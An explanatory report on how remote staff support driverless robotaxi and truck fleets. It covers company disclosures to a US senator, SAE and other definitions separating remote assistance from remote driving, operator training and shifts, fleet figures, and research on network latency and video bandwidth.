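# Remote assistance and teleoperation behind driverless robotaxi fleets

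## What remote staff do for a driverless fleet

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with nobody at the wheel. Several companies now sell robotaxi rides in American and Chinese cities. Their staff in operations centres, often far from the cars, help when the software has trouble interpreting a situation. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 70 of these staff on duty at any moment in February 2026, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo calls them agents, Zoox uses "tacticians" and Aurora uses "specialists", but "remote operator" is the general term for anyone who supports a driverless car from elsewhere.

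Much of what outsiders know about the job comes from companies' replies to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, who sent them questions about their remote staff in February 2026. Seven companies had replied by late March. They were describing themselves, and most left out figures that Markey asked for, but many gave specifics about tools, training and hours. The most useful comparison for a newcomer is in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, where Interiano (2026) likens the people who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

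### The basic terms

The field takes its vocabulary from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) sets out the relevant definitions. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: noticing and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, steering, braking, accelerating and using the lights. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of this in place of a human.

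SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over if something goes wrong. Driverless robotaxis use Level 4 systems, which drive only within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city in tolerable weather. If a Level 4 system fails or reaches those limits, it must bring the car to safety without a person taking over.

"Safety" can also mean reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over to the kerb is the obvious way to reach it. Interiano describes a truck that pulls safely off the freeway if it requests help and no specialist answers. A stop in a traffic lane can also qualify, so a robotaxi may meet the definition while blocking the street.

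SAE defines remote assistance as information that a distant human supplies, one event at a time, so that a trip can continue when the system meets a situation it cannot manage. The system performs the whole dynamic driving task throughout, and the human does not have to answer in real time. In remote driving, the human performs some or all of that task. Nearly all the work described in this section is remote assistance.

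### One request from start to finish

A car may come to a construction site where oddly placed cones clearly close a lane, but the system cannot tell which one. The car then sends a question to the operations centre. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an explainer for the public, uses this example and compares the request to phoning a friend.

Waymo's software matches each question to a free agent. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told Markey that only agents trained and certified for that kind of request can receive it. An agent's account opens only the tools the agent has passed a test to use, and agents can't access the systems that enforce these restrictions.

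The agent now sees live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional picture of what the car's sensors have detected. The agent can also rewind the video, which helps because they were not following the car beforehand and do not know how it got there.

The car stays in control after it sends a question to remote staff. It keeps driving if it can, or waits, and its system continues to process the scene. Often the scene changes, for example when a van pulls away and clears the view, and the car no longer needs an answer by the time someone could give one. McNamara says the "vast majority" of Waymo's requests end this way. Waymo treats the underlying counts as confidential, so outsiders cannot check how large that majority is.

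If the question is still open, the agent indicates which lane the cones close. The answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the time the agent needs to read the scene. The system then checks the answer against the car's current surroundings and can use it, delay acting on it or reject it. McNamara points to a video in which an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed merging back into the road, and the car did so.

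The agent then returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different car. The car stops if the help was not enough, or if the system calculates that stopping is safest, regardless of the agent's advice. It may later start driving again by itself. Otherwise, a roadside crew retrieves it.

SAE's definition covers situations that the system cannot manage, but by McNamara's account, Waymo's cars also send requests when the system could confidently proceed and more context might help. Counting every Waymo request as a software failure would therefore overstate the number of failures.

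### The kinds of work

Cabin checks are among the easier tasks for remote staff. Waymo's agents check whether anyone is still in the car and whether the last rider left a mess. Motional, a robotaxi company whose agents work in Las Vegas, doesn't equip them for these checks. It gives them only exterior camera and sensor feeds, with no video or sound from the cabin.

Short factual questions about the street, like the one about the cones, require a little more of the agent, and plan approval requires more still. Samuel Wempe, who replied for Motional, describes a car that meets unfamiliar traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops, and sends the agent the context and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked stretch without waiting for it to clear. At May Mobility, an Ann Arbor company that runs driverless vehicles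 for transit agencies and ride services, agents approve or suggest choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

The mix of such tasks changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. After the company improved its cars' lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, the share fell to about 6%. Motional does not give the total number of interactions, so these figures show what kind of work agents do but not how much.

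The human contributes most in path suggestion. Waymo describes three levels of suggestion. An agent can mark a lane as closed and leave the system to work out the consequences, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path for the system to consider. In Waymo's example, a truck and a Waymo car are together blocking a narrow street. Waymo's cars do not normally drive across private driveways, so the agent guides the car to make room for the truck to pass.

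Karen Steakley, who answered for Tesla, says its remote staff can make small forward or backward "nudges" at low speed, lock and unlock the doors, reboot systems and change the destination. In rare cases they may also take direct control of the car. They also talk to passengers who ask for help, over a two-way audio link.

Waymo's Event Response Team, made up of the company's most senior agents, all in the United States, handles crashes. The team deals with the police and the rider, arranges towing, and collects the photographs, police reports and sensor logs that go into Waymo's reports to regulators. Waymo built its cars to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a human confirms it, so the team does not have to order them off the road.

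Sometimes a police officer drives the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer at the scene of a shooting who needed a Waymo car out of the way. He took about 30 seconds to get in, then spent nearly a minute, in contact with the company, switching off the automated driving system and driving the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The company prepares first responders for such encounters with guides and in-person training, and says the training has reached more than 8,500 of them. A Waymo spokesperson told Futurism that first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars, but that the company does "not seek to make it the default".

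When remote staff cannot solve a problem, someone has to go to the car. Waymo's roadside assistance service retrieves cars manually, and Motional sends field staff to cars that remain stopped.

### Waiting for a request and watching the cars

A remote operator could in principle instead watch one or more cars continuously and step in on seeing trouble. In his letter, Markey compared remote operators to aircraft dispatchers. McNamara, a former Navy pilot, rejects the comparison because a dispatcher monitors a flight for its whole length and handles weather routing and mechanical oversight. Waymo's agents don't monitor a car until a request arrives.

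Tesla's operators similarly watch a queue of help requests, and they cannot connect to a car at will because internal software assigns every connection. Motional's agents also step in when the car's system sends a request, typically with the car stationary or moving very slowly.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is harder to classify. Its general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, writes that the tacticians' operation "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that tacticians are not "in the loop" until they receive a request. Both statements can be true if tacticians track the state of the fleet but do not assist with driving until a car requests help. He does not explain what the monitoring consists of.

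A person who watches a car continuously might notice something the software has missed, but one who only answers requests depends on the software to detect its own uncertainty. If the software misreads a scene with full confidence, it sends no request. McNamara acknowledges that Waymo does not intend remote assistance to help avoid collisions in real time, and leaves that to the car. Answering requests does let one agent serve many cars in a shift, with short, active tasks instead of hours of uneventful video.

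### Training, shifts and fatigue

Six of the seven companies told Markey they require their remote staff to hold a driving licence; Motional did not mention a licence. Drug tests and driving record checks are common, and Waymo also tests colour vision and spatial recognition.

Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes classroom teaching, practice on a closed course and work under close supervision. May Mobility starts with a "bootcamp" of several days, then moves trainees from simulation to live vehicles on private roads and finally to public roads. At Waymo, trainees practise on recordings of real events and take a certification test for each type of request. They must recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before taking live requests again. Waymo also measures agents' accuracy and speed, two targets that could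 conflict on a hard question.

Waymo had the testing firm TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the company follows an industry consortium's guidance. Their finding is better evidence than a letter, but they were checking Waymo against the industry's own guidance.

Hours differ a good deal:

- **Aurora** runs its trucks around the clock and assigns 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating four days on and three off with three on and four off. Staff must leave their workstations during breaks.
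- **Waymo** staggers its shifts, with 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. as one example and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. as another. A tired agent can log out, and the software passes new requests to somebody else.
- **Tesla** has about 7.5 hours of active work in a shift, two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch, for no more than five days in a row.
- **May Mobility** requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, plus a half-hour lunch. A day from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m. comes to 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work.

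Before each shift, May Mobility also has its agents fill in a questionnaire about whether they are rested and sober, and managers make their own assessment. Nuro, which supplies driving systems to carmakers and ride services, describes a fatigue programme in general terms but gives no hours. Zoox mentions regular breaks.

Aurora's 12 hours and May Mobility's seven are hard to compare because neither company discloses how often its vehicles request help. A shift with a request every five minutes is a different job from one with a request every hour.

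### How many cars these people support

Waymo's fleet is the easiest to follow. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported 3,000 vehicles in February, driving over four million miles and providing more than 400,000 rides a week. In May, a recall notice from the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), listed 3,791 of Waymo's driving systems. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 for late November and takes the recalls to cover the entire fleet. On these figures, the fleet grew by about half in nine months. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. In California alone, Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in September, according to Hubbard's calculation from state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

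Tesla's number is much less certain. The Texas state register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat robotaxis, in late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Registered cars are not necessarily in service, and riders will not have spotted every car that is. Neither figure includes the Model Y cars that Tesla also runs as robotaxis. Tesla announced in early December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but this total may include miles with a human supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

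The available figure for Zoox is a cap of 2,500 cars a year. It came with the federal permission Zoox received in July 2026 to charge for rides in its cars, which have no steering wheel (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

In China, Baidu's robotaxi service Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October 2026. Baidu's third-quarter results did not give a fleet size, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), so this comparison uses distance instead. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports about 34 million autonomous kilometres for the quarter. Waymo's cars, at their February pace, would drive about 84 million kilometres in the same time.

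## Where remote assistance ends and remote driving begins

McNamara told Markey that Waymo's remote staff never drive its cars. Steakley told him that Tesla's staff can take control of a car, at low speed and as a last resort. Waymo's staff can also prompt a stopped car to creep forward, and Tesla's can nudge one a short way. Whether either counts as driving depends on two definitions.

### The two definitions

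SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines remote assistance in section 3.23 and remote driving in section 3.24. The definition of assistance doesn't limit how much the human's information may change the trip, so a new destination and a path around an obstacle both qualify.

Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback, by a remote driver. The fallback is the response to a system failure, or to the car reaching the limits of where it can drive. Because performing part of the task is enough, a person who only works the brakes from a distance is already driving. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), a glossary entry from an EU-funded project, repeats SAE's notes that a remote driver does or completes the watching and responding, and has the authority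 to overrule the system's steering and speed. On this view, remote driving is not automation. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that a Level 4 car drops to Level 1 or 2 for as long as a human drives it from a distance.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE's organisation, published a best practice on remote assistance in November 2023. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". Aurora led the effort to write these definitions, according to Interiano, so the companies are partly measuring themselves against their own standard.

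AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes one of the consortium's examples, in which a car meets construction equipment in its lane. The car asks for confirmation because fresh temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where it does not normally drive. The assistant looks at the camera images and agrees, and the car follows the markings around the work. Although the assistant's answer decides where the car goes, the test still classes this as assistance because the system does all the steering, braking and watching for hazards. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to turn left influences the route in a similar way without driving.

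Britain's standards body, BSI (2023), defines the boundary more explicitly, counting any one of steering, braking or accelerating as remote driving, along with monitoring a car in order to make a safety-critical intervention. By that definition, a person whose job is to watch the road and press a stop button is a remote driver even before pressing it.

### Seven degrees of human control

The table arranges current designs roughly by how much the human does. "Not stated" means that the company did not give Markey the detail.

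| What the human does | Who steers | Who brakes | Who can refuse | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question (Waymo) | System | System | System can reject the answer | Car drives on to find a place to pull over |
| Approves a plan (Motional) | System | System | Agent can reject the plan; system can decline to carry it out | Car moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
| Suggests a path (Waymo, Zoox) | System | System | System can reject the path | Car can pull over by itself |
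| Prompts a stopped car forward at 2 mph (Waymo) | Fixed angles; who selects them is not stated | Not stated | Not stated for this tool | Not stated for this tool |
| Nudges the car forward or back (Tesla) | Not stated | Not stated | System checks the connection and the car's condition first | Not stated |
| Takes direct control, up to 10 mph (Tesla) | Operator | Operator | System can deny access and enforces the speed limit | Not stated |
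| Drives with wheel and pedals (Vay) | Remote driver | Remote driver | A safety driver, when one is aboard | Car needs a stop planned in advance |

The companies are clear about the first three rows and say much less about the next three, which is where the classification gets difficult.

### Questions, approvals and paths

Even answering a car's question, seemingly the mildest form of help, is hard to fit within SAE's definition of remote assistance. Recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, and in remote assistance the system is supposed to perform that whole task. Bogdoll and colleagues noticed that a remote assistant may therefore work out what an object is but, strictly speaking, cannot pass the label to the car. An agent who sees that the obstacle ahead is a plastic bag could tell the car to proceed, but could not tell it that the obstacle is a bag.

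The Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that Waymo's assistants appear to help decide what colour a traffic light is. He considers the talk of assistance a way for the industry to dodge accountability for removing safety drivers too early. One defence is that remote driving means performing the driving task in real time, while an answer that arrives seconds later is only one input to a system that keeps monitoring the road. This defence is stronger for a closed lane than for a traffic light, because a car that could not read the signal has little to check the human's answer against, though it can still stay out of a junction when another car is coming.

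To make room for such cases, Bogdoll and colleagues propose their own scale, whose levels rise with the car's ability. At level 0 the human can only watch, with no means of intervening. At level 1 the human does all the driving, and at level 2 software can step in to prevent a collision. At level 3 the human helps the car recognise objects or read hand gestures, at level 4 the human suggests goals or waypoints, and at level 5 the human only authorises options that the car offers. They class levels 3 to 5 as remote assistance, including help with object recognition, which SAE's wording excludes. On their scale, approving a plan is also further from driving than answering a question about an object.

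At Motional, the agent must accept the car's plan, and the system then evaluates the scene again at the moment of execution. If something has moved into the path, the car does not go. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay whatever its agents suggest. Motional's agents can also direct a car to move or to stop near an emergency scene, Wempe writes. That sounds more like an order than advice, but it is still remote assistance under SAE's test because the system has to find a safe way to carry it out.

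Paths are where the academic literature is most useful. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, sort remote control into six designs, and two of them involve drawing a line on the road:

- In **waypoint guidance**, the operator clicks points on a camera image or map. The points become a path that goes to the car. The car plans its own movement along that path, so it can deviate when something is in the way. They class this as remote assistance.
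- In **trajectory guidance**, the operator supplies a path together with a speed for each part of it, having done all the perceiving and planning. The car only tracks the line. They class this as remote driving, although the operator may be using a mouse.

SAE treats providing a pathway as an example of assistance. Majstorović and colleagues in effect split that example in two, according to whether the car may change the path. Their distinction seems better. Two operators could make the same mouse clicks on the same picture, but one of them would be driving because that operator's car could not change the path.

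However, the car's ability to refuse commands does not by itself determine whether the human is assisting or driving. In shared control, another of the six designs, the operator uses a steering wheel and pedals while software on the car overrides any command that would cause a collision. Majstorović and colleagues count this as remote driving because a human is steering in real time.

### Waymo's 2 mph tool and Tesla's controls

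Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of its Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

McNamara describes the tool right after telling Markey that Waymo has not used remote driving. He does not explain whether the car's system watches for obstacles during the manoeuvre, chooses the angle, or can decline to move. If it does all three, the agent is only telling the car when to go, and the tool is a form of assistance. If the agent picks the angle and the moment and the car obeys, a human is performing part of the driving task in real time, and SAE's definition has no exemption for low speeds. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit examined whether the work of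 Waymo's agents met the definition of remote assistance, but McNamara does not say whether the auditors looked at this tool.

It is also unclear whether Tesla's nudges count as remote assistance or remote driving. Steakley lists them among "discrete vehicle commands", alongside unlocking the doors and rebooting a system. A single short nudge fits that description, but a series of them does not if the operator watches the video after each one and decides whether to send the next.

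Tesla's direct control is clearly remote driving. Operators may use it only after every other kind of intervention has failed. They can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the automated driving system grants access, and they can then drive no faster than 10 mph. The software also limits acceleration and, before accepting any command, checks the connection quality and the car's health. Steakley writes elsewhere in her letter that direct input must begin from a standstill, which does not quite match the 2 mph rule, though the rule may allow for a car that is still rolling slightly.

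Tesla's system can reject the handover, and its limits still apply afterwards, but the remote operator steers. Steakley says the connection is checked before the car accepts a command, but she does not say what the car does if the connection drops while it is moving.

Such a narrow allowance has some precedent. A BSI standard for low-speed Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes covers remote driving "under very limited conditions", alongside monitoring and assistance. A 2020 report by Cummings and colleagues, which Bogdoll and colleagues summarise, also considers remote driving mostly for slow tasks, up to 15 km/h, which is close to Tesla's cap of about 16 km/h.

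### Driving with a wheel and pedals

The German company Vay has people drive its cars remotely, which Majstorović and colleagues call direct control. The car sends sensor data over a mobile network to the remote driver's display, and the driver's steering, throttle and brake commands travel back. This loop has to run continuously, so the driver can't look away as an agent can after approving a plan.

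*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a working service of this type, in which the remote driver has a 360-degree camera view and a headset that plays the sounds outside the car. The car uses more than one mobile network, so the remote driver stays connected if one fails.

Some of the best field evidence on how people handle remote driving comes from Hans (2025), a Vay employee who analysed 183 occasions on city streets in Las Vegas when a safety driver intervened because of the remote driver's performance. The interventions show that remote drivers sometimes needed correcting by someone in the car, but an error rate cannot be calculated without the distance driven. A remote driver working without a safety driver loses that protection, unless software on the car provides something similar.

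If the link fails, a robotaxi that was only receiving advice is still driven by its own system, but a car under direct control has lost its driver, and a sudden stop in moving traffic can cause a collision from behind. Engineers have therefore tried to build the stop into the controls. Majstorović and colleagues describe a design that turns every movement of the wheel and pedals into a short planned path ending at a standstill. Each new command replaces the last path, and if the commands stop coming, the car follows its current path until it halts. In an older version, the operator supplies path segments several metres long, and the car stops at the end of each one unless another has arrived. This version is safer when the connection is poor, but the car cannot adapt to a change partway through a segment.

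### What experienced operators make of commands

For *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) built a tablet interface on which the operator chooses commands such as "Bypass from Left" and the car works out the manoeuvre. They showed it to 14 specialists, 12 of whom had operated unmanned ground vehicles, many in the army with a wheel and pedals. In sessions averaging 90 minutes, each specialist worked through three scenes: police blocking the road, a merge into heavy traffic, and a fixed obstacle.

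Thirteen of the 14 participants thought commands were a realistic and desirable way to guide a car. Four of those added that it depends on the situation, and one estimated that commands would handle seven cases in ten and the rest would need manual driving. That is one person's guess, but the others' complaints suggest that the remaining cases involve heavy traffic, the scene participants found difficult. Several did not know what the "Progress Slowly" command would do, and one asked whether the car would move a fixed distance and stop. Another objected that drawing a path creates "something static in a dynamic world". Tesla's nudges would have the same problem in traffic, because by the time the operator has judged one small movement, the gap may have closed.

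The study had no direct-control condition, so participants compared the commands with their memories of driving. It also used a 175-screen prototype, so it could not test whether commands free a real car sooner. Tener and Lanir expect assistance to be faster and safer than direct control, partly because Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. That comparison comes from ordinary driving, but a car that needs help has usually met something unusual. Tener and Lanir's design keeps a wheel and pedals beside the tablet, with a button to switch modes and an indicator of who is in control. One participant misread the indicator and thought control had passed to the passenger.

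In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine experts to map out the steps of both remote driving and remote assistance, but their test with 36 people covered only assistance. The test compared two versions of a screen by having participants click waypoints on photographs of about 50 metres of an American street.

### Why companies choose one or the other

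One argument for letting people drive robotaxis remotely is that a car that has stopped safely by its own standards can still block other people. Tandon and colleagues collected such incidents, among them several cars in Austin that pulled over in severe weather and partly obstructed traffic, including at a ramp. Remote advice often gets such a car moving without anyone having to go to it. When advice fails, the car waits for a roadside crew or a police officer. Tesla says it has direct remote control so that it can promptly move a badly placed car without waiting for either.

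Advice also depends on the car's own software. Majstorović and colleagues show that waypoint guidance needs the car to perceive its surroundings and plan its own movement, while direct control needs little more than the sensors, the network and the car's ability to carry out commands. If the planner rejects every path, or a sensor detects false obstacles, suggesting routes won't get the car moving, but a person with direct control could drive it to the kerb. Remote driving is therefore most valuable when the automated system is working worst, which is also when that system is least able to catch the human's mistakes.

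The first argument against remote driving is delay, which McNamara gives as Waymo's reason for never having used it. If a remote assistant answers late, the car loses some time, and the system can ignore the answer if the scene has changed. A remote driver, however, steers using an out-of-date image. Tesla's speed limits reduce the effect of the delay but don't eliminate it. A car travels about 0.9 metres per second at 2 mph and 4.5 at 10 mph, compared with more than 13 at 30 mph.

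If commands take less time and attention than steering, as Tener and Lanir argue, they also let an operator move on to the next car sooner. Tener and Lanir add that the same command works for a small car or a shuttle bus, while a remote driver would have to learn how each one handles.

Remote driving also creates a security risk, because outsiders might try to steer the cars through the same channel the company uses. Aurora's trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither staff nor outsiders can drive one from a distance, according to Interiano. When a truck cannot use the advice it receives, however, someone has to go out to it. Tesla accepts the risk and protects the channel with a hardware login, encryption and its speed limits.

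None of the seven companies told Markey how long a stuck vehicle typically waits for a crew, so outsiders cannot work out how much time remote driving would save. Still, even Waymo, which otherwise rejects remote driving, built a tool to move a car remotely by a few metres on a fast road, where waiting for the crew is most dangerous.

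## Delay and bandwidth in the link between car and operator

A remote operator always sees the street slightly late, and the car receives the operator's reply even later. The delay is usually a fraction of a second. Whether it matters depends mostly on whether the operator is driving the car or advising it.

### Where the time goes

Each step in the loop between car and operator adds delay. A camera captures a frame, and a computer in the car compresses it because raw video is too large for most mobile connections. A modem sends the frame over the uplink to a nearby mast, and the internet carries it to the operations centre. Another computer decodes the frame and displays it. The operator looks, decides, and clicks or turns a wheel. The command travels back over the downlink, and the car carries it out.

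Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, timed several of these steps on a Kia Soul in Luxembourg, using an ordinary 5G phone as the modem. Video took 202 milliseconds (ms) on average to get from the camera to the operator's screen, and sometimes more than 300. A command and the car's acknowledgement together took only 47 ms. Handling the video therefore probably caused most of the delay, and a faster network would have reduced it little for this car. The team timed the video by filming two clocks side by side, which is accurate only to about 50 ms, but the difference between the video and command times is much larger than that.

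The car's own machinery can be slower than either. Because of delays in the network and the steering system, the wheels sometimes took up to 750 ms to follow a command. Testouri and colleagues judged the system safe only below 20 km/h, but they based this on the measured delays and did not test how drivers responded to hazards.

### Latency and response time

One-way latency is the time a signal takes to travel between car and operator in one direction. Round-trip latency covers both directions. Response time runs from the car's request to its receipt of an answer. It is much longer because it includes the wait for a free agent and the time that agent spends reading the scene.

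The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the companies by letter how long a car waits before a human begins to help, and how long the car then takes to act on the human's input. Both are parts of the response time, but most companies that gave a figure gave the transmission delay instead. McNamara gave both response time and transmission delay for Waymo and pointed out the difference. The table uses the figures in the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, some of which came from follow-up correspondence. The distances are delay multiplied by speed.

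| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case | Distance covered at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not given | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not given | 3.4 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 1.3–1.9 m; 6.7 m at worst |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | 2.7 m |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | 4.5 m at worst |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given | 4.0 m and 1.1 m |
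| Tesla | Not given | Not given | – |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | – |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because none of the companies explains which steps it timed. Motional's split suggests that it included the time spent handling video, which delays only the trip to the agent. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar split for a one-tenth-scale car on a real wireless network, with about 300 ms from car to operator and 100 ms the other way. A company that timed a small packet of data instead would report a shorter delay, even though its agents would see the video no sooner.

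McNamara argues that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, since Waymo's American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Distance still matters across an ocean, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and so takes at least 60 ms to travel the roughly 12,000 kilometres to the Philippines. That is more than half of the extra delay that Waymo reports.

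### What the distances imply

At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 ms. If video took that long to reach a remote driver, a pedestrian stepping into the road would be 3.4 metres closer to the car than they appeared on screen. If the braking command took as long to return, the car would travel another 3.4 metres before braking, in addition to the distance covered while the driver reacted. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for direct control, a car travels only 0.7 metres during a 150 ms delay. Network and video delay affects every correction a remote driver makes, so it largely determines how fast they can safely drive.

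Remote assistance works on a longer timescale. Waymo gives no exact average response time, but if a response took ten seconds, latency of 250 ms each way would account for half a second, or 5% of the total. Moving the agent from the Philippines to Arizona would save 0.2 seconds, while a clearer screen that let the agent decide two seconds sooner would save ten times as much. Even if the average were three seconds, most of the delay would still come from the agent.

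A car at 30 mph covers 134 metres in ten seconds, so it cannot keep driving towards a problem at normal speed and rely on advice arriving in time. It has to request help early, slow down, stop, or solve the problem itself.

Advice can go out of date even when the car is stopped. Nalevanko writes that a Zoox car would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality, but the car must perceive what has changed.

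### The 300-millisecond figure

Markey warned in his February letters that latency "as small as 300 milliseconds" can reduce driving performance. His office's later report says that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous. The letters and the report both cite the same experiment, which Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues described in *Teleoperation* (2019).

In one study, 28 people used a driving simulator with three monitors, a steering wheel and pedals. They drove along a winding road, weaved between pylons and parked, doing each task with 0, 150 and 300 ms of delay added in each direction. The simulator took about 67 ms to respond, so the total round-trip delay was roughly 67, 367 or 667 ms.

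Adding 300 ms to the round trip reduced average speed in the slalom from 20.1 to 17.9 km/h. Participants also turned the wheel further and reported a higher workload, but their lane-keeping was not significantly worse. Adding 600 ms reduced speed to 14.9 km/h and increased the car's sideways wander by about a third, and participants left the lane more often. On the winding road, only the longer delay significantly worsened lane-keeping. Neither delay made a measurable difference in parking, at about 4 km/h.

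Neumeier and colleagues recommend keeping the round-trip delay under 300 ms. Neumeier (2023) repeats this limit in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* and says that skilled, trained operators should be able to handle it. Other researchers cite the experiment's one-way settings, where "300 ms" means the longer delay. Markey's office compared the 300 ms limit with the companies' one-way latencies, which makes the companies look better than they should. If the return trip takes as long, Waymo's American figure doubles to 300 ms and its overseas figure to 500 ms. Motional's two figures add up to 380 ms.

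The bigger problem is that all the participants steered continuously and none advised a car, so the experiment gives no limit for remote assistance. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set one. The experiment is also a limited test of danger because the participants were untrained and the roads had no other traffic.

The result is more relevant to Tesla's direct control, which is capped at 10 mph (16 km/h). That is faster than the speed in the parking task, where delay made no measurable difference, and slower than the speed in the slalom without delay. Delay did make a measurable difference in the slalom. Without a latency figure from Tesla, outsiders can't say how much margin the cap leaves.

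### Newer driving experiments

*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) tested delay and poor video together. Twenty-five people, most of them from a university, each drove five times along a simulated route with construction sites, pedestrians and a faulty railway crossing. One drive had sharp video and no added delay. The other four combined 100 or 300 ms of added delay with video at 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second.

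Even in the best condition, the delay between turning the wheel and seeing the result was about 413 ms, so the study compared only slow links. The team calls this delay glass-to-glass latency, but Testouri and colleagues use that term for the trip from camera to screen alone, so the two numbers are not comparable.

With 300 ms of added delay, participants made more steering corrections. Their average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition when the video ran at 2,000 kilobits per second, but the team could not show this at 500. Crashes were about 2.3 times as frequent with 300 ms added as with 100 ms, but there were so few that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues emphasize heart rate most, which they say rose with delay and with poor video. However, their results table lists both a faster heart rate and longer gaps between beats.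 A faster heart rate should mean shorter gaps, so this finding needs checking.

People steering a mobile robot also slowed down as delay grew, with the first significant drop in speed between 200 and 300 ms, according to *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025). This agrees only roughly with Neumeier and colleagues, since a robot and a simulated car handle differently, but in both cases people slowed down to keep control.

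Experience probably matters too. In the Las Vegas data, Hans found that safety-related events, including late braking for traffic signs, were most frequent among remote drivers with less than 200 km of practice. He lists latency and the loss of physical feedback from the car among the problems the system needs to improve. The data come from normal operation, so they cannot show how many cases of late braking were due to delay and how many to inexperience.

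Researchers disagree about whether a changing delay is worse than a steady one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which operators coped better with small, stable delays. Neumeier and colleagues could not confirm this. In their experiment, the workload score was 10 with a varying delay, compared with 7.5 for the shorter constant delay and 13 for the longer one. But the varying drive used a different road, so the comparison is weak. Still, 17 of the 28 participants named unpredictable delay as their main problem after the varying drive. Nine named it after driving with the longer constant delay, which suggests that people find it hard to distinguish varying delay from constant delay.

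### Getting video out of the car

A remotely operated car sends a lot of data and receives very little, but mobile networks mostly serve people who download. *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (2026) describes a test network that reserved four download time slots for every upload slot.

The most detailed measurements on public networks come from Minneapolis, where Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues drove loops of 4 to 6 km around the city centre about 70 times while streaming recorded sensor data to a nearby server (*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, 2025). On T-Mobile, the carrier they studied most closely, downloads averaged 527 megabits per second and uploads averaged 78. One camera needs about 8 megabits per second, while a lidar, the laser sensor that maps the surroundings in three dimensions, needs 277. Each raw lidar frame took about six seconds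 to arrive.

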